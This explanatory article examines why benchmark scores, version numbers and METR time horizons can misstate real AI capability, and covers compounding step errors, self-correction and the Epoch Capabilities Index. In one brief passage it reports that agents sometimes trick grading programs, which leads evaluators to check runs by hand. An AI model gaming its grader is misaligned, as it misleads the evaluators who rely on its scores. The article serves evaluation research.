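# Why small AI model updates can hide large changes in real-world capability

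## What do benchmark scores and version numbers tell us about a new AI model?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regularly release new versions of their large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, and usually announce each one with its scores on a few well-known tests. A new model can score almost the same as its predecessor on one of these tests and still do much more in practical work. A score can also jump when the model is barely better at practical work.

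### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results. Researchers run an AI system on every task and publish the percentage it completes successfully. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, who works at the Berkeley nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, describes the usual life of a benchmark. Models do very poorly when the benchmark is new, developers improve them, and eventually scores reach 100%, or stop a little short because some of the tasks contain errors. The benchmark is then saturated and no longer separates the leading models. A new model's headline score, the result that a developer or the press uses to sum it up, can come from a benchmark at any stage of this process.

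SWE-bench Verified is a good example because it became a standard test of programming ability. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Somebody had reported each problem on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and a developer had since fixed it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the marking procedure. The AI system receives the report and the project's code, then edits the files without seeing the tests used to mark its work. Some of those tests failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, so they check whether the system has solved the problem. Others passed both before and after, so they check whether the system's edit has broken something else. The system gets credit for the problem only if every test passes, regardless of how tidy its code is.

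Each of the benchmark's 500 problems is worth 0.2 percentage points, so a model that gains one point has solved a net five more problems. A one-line correction counts as much as a repair that would take a developer half a day. Most of the repairs are small. The developers OpenAI recruited to check the tasks estimated that 196 would take under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. Brand and Denain, reviewing the benchmark for the research group Epoch AI, rate it among the best public tests of AI coding but say it is limited by its focus on simple bug fixes in familiar projects.

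A score also depends on how good the tasks are. SWE-bench Verified exists because the original SWE-bench contained many problems that were close to impossible for reasons unrelated to programming skill. For example, one problem's hidden test required a warning message whose exact wording appeared nowhere in the problem report. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks, three to a task, and removed any task in which at least one of the three saw a serious flaw. This eliminated 68.3% of them. GPT-4o, the company's leading model at the time, scored 16% on the original set and, with no change to the model, 33.2% on the cleaned one. Easier tasks may account for part of the rise, but success rates also went up among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed broken tasks.

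Two scores published under the same benchmark name may not be comparable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on the 484 of 500 problems that run properly on its own computers, and in February 2026 Epoch made a major upgrade to the software that models use to attempt them.

### Agents and harnesses

A language model by itself only produces text. To repair a program, it has to open files, run commands and see the results. For this it needs a harness (many researchers say "scaffold"), the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model writes a command in an agreed format, the harness runs it, and the result is added to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text. A language model that chooses actions and reads their results in such a loop is called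 an agent.

Harnesses range from very plain to elaborate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, gave most of their models little more than the ability to run Python code and system commands, plus a simple way of keeping the growing record short enough for the model to read. Other harnesses make several attempts at a problem and review them before choosing one. The difference can swamp the difference between models. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier selection of the original problems, OpenAI noted that the same model, GPT-4, scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. The main SWE-bench Verified leaderboard mixes all these kinds of system, which is why SWE-bench also runs a "Bash Only" comparison intended to evaluate the language models themselves. (Some writers use "evaluation harness" for the program that runs the marking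 tests, which is a different thing.)

### The time horizon

A percentage score applies only to the tasks in that benchmark, so 60% on one benchmark can't be compared with 30% on a harder one. Once models score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer show how later models compare. Kwa and colleagues proposed a scale that saturates less quickly, measured in human working time. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human takes to complete tasks that the model is predicted to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%.

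The measurement starts with tasks of very different lengths. The original study used 170 tasks, mostly about software, all of which a computer could grade. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting part of a financial testing tool to run much faster on a graphics chip takes eight hours.

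METR collected over 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, mostly from professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. For most tasks, the official length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For tasks with no usable timings, the length is an expert's estimate. Such tasks make up 29% of METR's later set of 228, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

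In the original study, each agent made about eight attempts at every task, and the researchers recorded each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a sliding score, they set the pass mark at the level of human performance, so partial progress usually counted as a failure.

The last step is to fit a curve through these results. Agents nearly always manage the very short tasks and mostly fail the very long ones, and a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S, describes the slide from one to the other:

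$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, and *p* is the model's chance of completing it. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. The values of *h* and β are the ones that best fit the agent's record. When *t* equals *h*, the inner bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

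The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives *p* = 0.8, and it is always shorter than the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15. Because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic time scale, these figures imply that the model's predicted success falls to 20% at around four hours. A "time horizon of an hour" therefore describes a gradual decline in predicted success, from 80% on 15-minute tasks to 20% on four-hour tasks.

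Horizons have grown a great deal since then. Model abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### What the time horizon does not mean

If a model has a time horizon of 24 hours, the hours refer to how long tasks take people, not how long the model runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A collection of short jobs also doesn't count as a long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system takes long because each repair exposes a new fault that can only be understood in light of the earlier ones.

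GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it was expected to succeed about half the time on tasks of that length. That average combines tasks with consistent results and tasks where the result varies between attempts. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which tasks the model does reliably can get far more out of it than the average suggests.

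A horizon of eight hours does not mean that a model can do a working day of somebody's job. The human timings come from people new to the project, who had to find their way around. On a small number of real repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held generally, a "two-hour" task would take an insider 7 to 24 minutes. The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions, a checkable result and no colleagues to consult, and they mainly involve software. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a screen and operating it.

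According to the same note, a doubled horizon does not necessarily mean that people can hand over twice as much work. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each rescue will take longer. For some tasks, where errors have serious consequences and are hard to spot, a model may be worth using only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, and a 50% horizon gives little idea of when a model will reach that rate.

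### Version numbers

Scores and time horizons come from measurements, but a version number is a name the company picks. No outside body defines what a step of 0.1 should mean, and a company doesn't have to keep its own steps the same size. A point release, such as a move from 4.5 to 4.6, is an update the company presents as a minor version of an existing model, whether or not the change is small. Between November 2025 and April 2026, METR added four OpenAI models to its charts, with names running from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to GPT-5.4. Only some of the names included "Codex", the company's label for its coding products.

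Model names track ability badly, at least by the rough measure of time horizons. GPT-5 had a whole new number and matching publicity, but its horizon of two hours and 17 minutes was only about one and a half times the one hour and 32 minutes of OpenAI's earlier model o3. These are METR figures, which tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. Claude Opus 4.6 was nominally a minor update to Opus 4.5, yet Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimated horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve, though with a very wide margin of error.

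### Score, capability, use and effect

Some of the confusion about new models comes from treating test scores as capability, when the two can change separately. A test score is the result of one model in one harness on one version of a set of tasks. Capability is what the model can do under good conditions, with suitable tools, clear instructions and enough computing time. Evaluators can't observe capability directly, so they try to get close to it through elicitation, the effort put into drawing out a model's best performance. METR, for instance, tries a new model on a small practice set, picks a harness that suits it and fixes failures unrelated to ability before running the main test on separate tasks.

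A score can greatly understate a model's capability, as GPT-4's 2.7% did, or overstate it. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public websites, so a model may have seen the fixes during training. Brand and Denain rate this risk as high. Agents also sometimes trick the grading program, so METR's staff check suspicious runs by hand before publishing a figure.

Use is what people get done with the model in their own work, where requests are vague and much of the relevant knowledge is known to colleagues but not written down. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI found its models weaker on real tasks from its employees than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original set. People disagree about how to interpret the gap. Good data on use are also scarce.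 In his conversation with Rein, AXRP host Daniel Filan wished for simple counts, such as downloads of AI-written fiction, but then noted that heavy use need not mean much benefit, because METR had found that software developers were bad at estimating how much AI helped them.

Effect is what changes in the world as a result, such as more working software, faster research or more successful break-ins. It depends on things that no test of the model alone can measure. To turn a time horizon into a gain in research speed, METR would need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for results, checking them and doing the remaining work by hand. Effect also depends on what the model is used for. A model that succeeds half the time is of little use for a job where every mistake is serious and hard to detect. But someone trying to break into a computer system may need it to succeed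 only once, because they can try again after each failure.

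## How can a small gain in accuracy greatly extend the tasks an agent can finish?

Much office work consists of easy steps that all have to go right. For example, in one task from *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI agents, students have emailed in their homework. The agent has to find the Python programs attached to the emails, run each one and enter a grade of 10 or 0 in the course system. If a student has submitted more than once, only the latest program counts. A script checks the final result, and a mistake over one student can fail the whole task. The test has 108 tasks involving everyday and professional software, which took around 20 rounds of tool use on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model tested at the time, completed 38.6% of the tasks.

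On tasks like these, a small improvement in step accuracy (the chance that the agent carries out one step correctly) can greatly increase how much it finishes.

### How errors compound

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, that its steps are independent of one another, and that it can never repair a mistake. Its chance of getting two steps right is *p* × *p*, and its chance of getting *n* steps right is *p*ⁿ. To find the length of task that it finishes with probability *s*, set *p*ⁿ equal to *s* and take logarithms:

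$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Step accuracy | Errors per 1,000 steps | Length finished with 50% probability | Length finished with 80% probability | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 7 steps | 2 steps | 0.003% |
| 99% | 10 | 69 steps | 22 steps | 37% |
| 99.5% | 5 | 138 steps | 45 steps | 61% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 693 steps | 223 steps | 90% |

Raising an agent's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it removes nine in ten errors, so the agent can finish tasks about ten times as long. When errors are rare, the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of finishing is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles that number. Raising accuracy from 80% to 90% also halves the error rate, but it only takes the agent from about three steps to between six and seven.

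As a rough illustration, an agent that finishes 38.6% of 20-round tasks would be getting about 95.4% of rounds right. Halving its errors would raise its accuracy per round to 97.7% and its completion rate to 62%.

The formula appears in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). Its assumptions resemble those in a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha and colleagues point out that small improvements become very valuable once step accuracy is high, by the same arithmetic of compounding errors that people usually take as bad news for language models. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task from 69 steps to 138. Further rises to 99.75% and about 99.87% double it to 276 and then 552. Each gain in accuracy is half the size of the one before, so a chart of step accuracy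 would seem to level off while the length of task kept doubling.

### The running-sum experiment

An agent can fail a long task because it planned badly, lacked knowledge or made a mistake on a routine step. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that rules out the first two causes. They gave the model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn they gave it a word, and it had to look up the number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The dictionary contained all the knowledge the model needed, and each word determined what it had to do next.

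In one experiment, two families of open models, Qwen3 (with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Gemma3 (4, 12 and 27 billion), answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although most of them would have scored about the same on a one-step test.

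The models failed sooner than the formula would suggest because their accuracy fell during the run. Two possible reasons were the growing amount of text they had to read and the presence of their own mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length does some harm. Wrong answers in the record lowered it further, which the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with another error. Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, handled a long, correct record almost perfectly, but errors in it still made them less accurate.

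Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to "think", which means writing out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers found that this reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. Models without thinking did better when shown only the most recent turns. Telling models to check their previous total had mixed results, partly because the checking is a long calculation that can also go wrong.

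In another experiment, the researchers gave each model all its words at once and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get beyond six. If the simple formula applied here, GPT-5's step accuracy would be about 99.99% and Claude 4 Sonnet's about 99.95%, so a gap of 0.04 percentage points would account for a fivefold difference in length. These results are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all the ones tested. Because a model could in principle add up a list without going through it in order, the researchers also had models multiply chains of small matrices, which is harder to do all at once. The pattern was much the same.

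### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes in other tasks?

Adding up numbers is far simpler than most work, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also reviewed other researchers' notes on failed runs in three more realistic agent benchmarks, and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of the failures in GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% in ALFWorld (a simulated household). In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. Such judgments are subjective, and an agent can also repeat itself because it doesn't know what else to try.

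*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested one of the same models, Qwen3-8B without thinking, but scored the parts of each step separately. The model processed 400 records one at a time, numbering each, doing a small sum and flagging any record it had seen before. It made no numbering errors over 8,000 steps, but its error rate in recognizing duplicates rose from about 2 per thousand in the first half of the run to 11 per thousand in the second, partly because the second half included repeats from much further back. A single figure for step accuracy would hide this difference.

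Serval then changed one of the model's earlier lines so that its count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each message, the model corrected itself within two steps in all 20 runs. Without the reminder, each new line followed correctly from the one before, so a person glancing at the latest output would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

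Thinking may not protect models from every kind of earlier mistake. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check those solutions before solving it. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20%. On one set of competition problems, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 52% to 18% with one wrong solution. GPT-5 lost only about six percentage points on two of the four mathematics sets and almost nothing on the others. Telling models that the earlier solution was wrong didn't restore their accuracy. These results don't contradict those of Sinha and colleagues, because a flawed attempt at the same problem is probably harder to ignore than a wrong total from an earlier turn. They suggest that an agent is more at risk of error when revising its own failed work than when moving on to a fresh step.

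In a longer test of exact record-keeping, Pai and Xian (2026, *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*) had the open model gpt-oss-120b calculate a cryptographic hash through 196 tool calls, copying exact numbers from one call to the next. Of the 34 runs that produced an answer, 21 (62%) were correct, whereas the formula gives only 14% for a step accuracy of 99%. However, another 71 runs produced no answer because the model got stuck or stopped early, or the researchers aborted the run during development. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 20%, about what the formula gives for a step accuracy of 99.2%. The model did far better on services that passed its earlier reasoning back to it at each turn, so its step accuracy could vary greatly between services.

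### What happens when agents repair their mistakes

The formula also assumes that a single error makes the whole task fail. In practice, an agent that clicks the wrong box often notices and tries again. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents repaired 725 of these errors without help, usually within two or three steps, although one repair took 78.

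Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 588 errors in 304 runs on one set of computer tasks and repaired 45.6% of them. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made 343 errors in 339 runs and repaired 65.9%. Errors per run fell by about half, but because the newer model also repaired a larger share of its errors, unrepaired errors per run fell by two-thirds, from about 1.05 to 0.35.

If an agent makes an error on a fraction *e* of its steps and repairs a fraction *r* of those errors, the error rate in the formula becomes *e*(1 − *r*), the share of steps that cause lasting damage. With an error on 1% of steps, the repair rates of the two Claude models would give them a 50% chance of finishing tasks of about 127 and 203 steps, compared with 69 for an agent that never repairs anything. The newer model's tasks could be 60% longer even if it made just as many mistakes. A test that scored each step in isolation would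 miss this improvement.

Repairing only some errors usually isn't enough to finish a task. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they repaired every error the researchers had identified, compared with 18% when they repaired only some and 21% when they repaired none. Part of the gap may reflect easier tasks, where agents are more likely both to fix their mistakes and to finish.

Duan and colleagues also found that after an agent had repaired one error, it repaired 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of errors of a different type. This seems to conflict with self-conditioning. Perhaps a mistake does less harm if the record also contains the correction. But the pattern could also arise because some types of error are easier to fix than others.

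### The half-life of an agent

Steps are hard to count in real work. Writing a function could be one step or fifty. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used minutes of human working time instead. Ord, of the University of Oxford, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. The success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying material, and the agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life. If the horizon is *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

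$$2^{-t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time, and the tasks it completes 99% of the time are about a seventieth as long. An agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person two hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than two minutes.

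This curve fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the data may have mixed people of different ability.

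Ord abandoned the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that every model's failure rate seemed to fall as the task went on. If so, agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life suggests and worse on very short ones. Two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20, and Ord called horizons at such high reliability "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

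The apparent fall in the failure rate could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of easy tasks, where an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and hard tasks, where it has a 10% chance. Its average success rate is 50% on one-hour tasks and 41% on two-hour tasks, whereas a half-life of one hour would give 25% on the two-hour tasks. The agent seems to become more reliable after the first hour because nearly all its successes on two-hour tasks come from the easy ones, but its failure rate stays constant within each task.

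Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that time-horizon curves of the usual shapes can't show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task, however precisely researchers measure them. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing each task of a given length, two attempts at the same task both succeed 25% of the time. If it always completes half the tasks and never completes the rest, both attempts succeed 50% of the time. Using such comparisons on METR's data, Zhao found no evidence that the failure rate falls during a task. The five leading models in METR's older data showed signs that it rises, as it would if errors led to more errors. But in the newer data, these signs disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. Even a real rise might only mean that longer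 tasks are disproportionately hard.

### Tasks that an agent always fails

In METR's repeated runs, all of a model's attempts at a given task had the same result 83% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that this figure would be only about 60% if each run succeeded or failed independently, with a probability that depended only on the model and the length of the task. GPT-5, for example, always completed some tasks and never completed others.

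An agent may always fail a task because one step needs an ability it doesn't have. Fewer slips on the other steps won't help, but a new model with that ability may suddenly complete a whole group of tasks that need it. Compounding matters most for tasks the agent only sometimes completes.

The mix also determines how much retrying helps. An agent with an independent 25% chance on each attempt at a task has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. If it instead always completes a quarter of the tasks and never completes the others, ten tries are no better than one.

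### When handing over a task saves time

Even a modest gain in an agent's success rate can change whether it is worth using. Suppose a task would take a person *T* minutes, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes *r* minutes. If the agent fails, the person does the whole task by hand. From here on, let *p* stand for the chance that the agent completes the whole task. With the agent, the person spends *r* + (1 − *p*)*T* minutes on average, so the average saving is

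$$pT - r$$

If a task takes a person one hour and delegating it takes 12 minutes of instruction and checking, an agent that succeeds 25% of the time saves 3 minutes on average. An agent that succeeds 35% of the time saves 9. If the task has 100 steps and the compounding formula applies, the agent's step accuracy only has to rise from about 98.6% to 99.0% to triple the time saved.

The agent breaks even at a success rate of *r*/*T*, or 20%. At 15% it wastes 3 minutes of the person's time, so a sensible person wouldn't use it. An improvement from 15% to 25% could therefore take somebody from not using an agent to using it every day, which may partly explain why developers reported a sudden change in late 2025. Different tasks have different break-even points, so a steady improvement would make agents worthwhile for one kind of work after another.

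So far, the sum assumes that the person notices every failure. Suppose that in a fraction *u* of cases the work is wrong but passes the check, and that each such error eventually costs *C* minutes, including the time to redo the task. The average saving becomes

$$pT - r - u(C - T)$$

Suppose the agent that succeeds 35% of the time also makes undetected errors in 5% of its results, and each takes four hours to fix. The last term is then 5% of 180 minutes, or 9 minutes, which cancels the whole saving. Until the person discovers the errors, which might take some time, the agent appears to succeed 40% of the time and save 12 minutes per task.

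More careful checking would catch some of these errors but take longer. If it raised *r* from 12 minutes to 20, the agent would save only one minute per task, even if no errors got through.

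## Why does the size of a score gain not show the size of a capability gain?

A seemingly small rise in step accuracy, from 99% to 99.5%, may be the same improvement as a doubling of the tasks an agent can finish. Similarly, benchmark scores are usually good evidence of which of two models is better, but not of how much better it is.

### Ranks and distances

The finishing places in a race show who beat whom, but not by how much. Places form an ordinal scale, on which only the order has meaning. On an interval scale, equal gaps also mean equal differences, so a ten-second gap between finishing times is the same anywhere in the field. Celsius is an interval scale too, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water. "Twice as much" has meaning only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, as running times and temperatures in kelvin do.

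A benchmark score is a ratio scale when it counts solved problems, so a model that scores 20% has solved twice as many as one that scores 10%. But people usually read the score as a measure of something else, such as skill at software engineering. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that scores read this way can rank models but can't show how far apart they are.

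Inferring a capability from a score takes two steps: from the score to the skill the test measures, and from that skill to the one people care about. A higher score usually still means more capability after both steps, but the size of the difference is harder to infer. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but hardly anyone would conclude that they are 50% better. The size of a score gap shows the size of a capability gap only when both steps are nearly exact, as in sprinting, where someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 meters is about half as fast as a professional. AI is more like football, where speed and strength are easy to measure, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at the game.

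The value of an extra point also depends on the task. An autopilot that gives the correct control inputs 95% of the time may be as useless as one that does so 60% of the time, so nearly all the value comes from the last fraction of a percent. For a model that looks for scientific breakthroughs, even a 1% success rate could be transformative, and later gains would matter less.

### The same ten points

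Describing equal score gains by the failures they remove can help show the problem. Here, the odds are the number of successes per failure.

| Rise in score | Failures per 100 tasks | Fall in failures | Odds of success multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 50 to 40 | 20% | 1.5 |
| 80% to 90% | 20 to 10 | 50% | 2.25 |
| 89% to 99% | 11 to 1 | 91% | 12 |

None of these columns is the true size of the gain. A company that pays someone to redo every failed task cares about the fall in failures. A mathematician with 100 unsolved problems gets ten more solutions in every row.

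Some small gains may also be luck. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified are a sample of the bugs that a model might have to fix. If it solves 80% of them, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in such a sample, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 percentage points. The model's success rate on similar problems could easily be anywhere from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

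Comparing two models on the same problems is more precise than comparing them on different sets, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Suppose that on a 500-problem test, a new model solves 20 problems that the old one failed and fails 15 that the old one solved. Its net gain is five problems, or one point, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. That result is compatible with no improvement or with a true improvement of three points.

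### Ceilings and broken questions

Scores can't pass 100%, so they have to level off near the top even if models keep improving. Broken questions can make them level off sooner. OpenAI screened SWE-bench Verified for such questions in 2024, but many remained two years later.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, the company audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, one hidden test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. Another problem described only one bug, but its tests checked the fixes for three.

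Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so if no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 83.6%. The six-point rise removed about a quarter of all failures, but in that case it would have removed more than two-thirds of the failures that a model could have avoided.

The actual limit was less clear because models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter that the problem description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included details from the software's release notes. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some original fixes or problem descriptions. OpenAI concluded that gains increasingly depended on how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and it stopped reporting the score. A model could therefore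 make real progress while its score on this benchmark barely changed, and any rise could come partly from memory.

OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, and later audited it too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review assisted by AI agents identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249.

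If a broken task were always impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%. The best model scored ten points more than that, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the whole benchmark. On other broken tasks, a model might have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original fix. Broken tasks can thus push a score up as well as hold it down, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. (Even a valid pass doesn't mean that the project's reviewers would accept the code.)

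### Putting many tests on one scale

A researcher who combines many tests can still compare models after they have saturated some of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, does this. It is a capability index, a single number for a model's general ability, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind it:

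$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise as *C* passes *D*, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the time-horizon formula. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%.

A computer estimates *C*, *D* and α by finding the values that best fit all the known scores together. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

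Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, the expected score on ARC-AGI is

$$\sigma\big(0.21 \times (150 - 145.4)\big) = \sigma(0.966) \approx 72\%$$

A model with an ECI of 145 would be expected to score 48% on ARC-AGI, so a five-point ECI gain adds 24 percentage points. The same gain raises the WeirdML score only from 49% to 59%. The pattern reverses higher up the scale. By the same formula, a rise from 160 to 165 adds about three points on ARC-AGI, from 95.5% to 98.4%, but more than six on WeirdML.

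The slope depends on how widely the test designer varies the difficulty of the questions. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to changes near that level but barely detects others. Varying the difficulty widens the test's range but leaves fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

### What the curve assumes

How much capability the formula assigns to a score gain depends on the choice of curve. With σ, going from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% all take the same increase in capability. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability from 0% to 100% and then stopped, the first of those gains would represent more than three times as much capability as the last.

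The two curves fit the data almost equally well, so the data give little reason to choose one over the other. In figures from Ho and colleagues that Lewis cites, the curves account for 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), a paper on measuring machine intelligence, describes a general version of this problem, in which researchers can stretch or squeeze such a scale in any way that preserves the order and still have an equally valid model.

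The same ECI gain multiplies the odds of a correct answer by different amounts on different tests, because the tests have different slopes. By Epoch's figures, five points multiply the odds by about 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI. Some researchers defend these scales by saying that a given step always multiplies the odds by the same amount, but that requires equal slopes. Even with equal slopes, Lewis points out, the scale would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, which isn't the same as ability at the work those questions represent.

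Epoch AI's *FAQ* is more favorable, describing the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. However, Ho and colleagues' original version of the scale put the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at possibly twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, though many people had been more impressed by the earlier jump. The researchers suggested that the data on older models were too sparse, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later jump less noticeable. Lewis sees no reason to expect the distances to match people's impressions.

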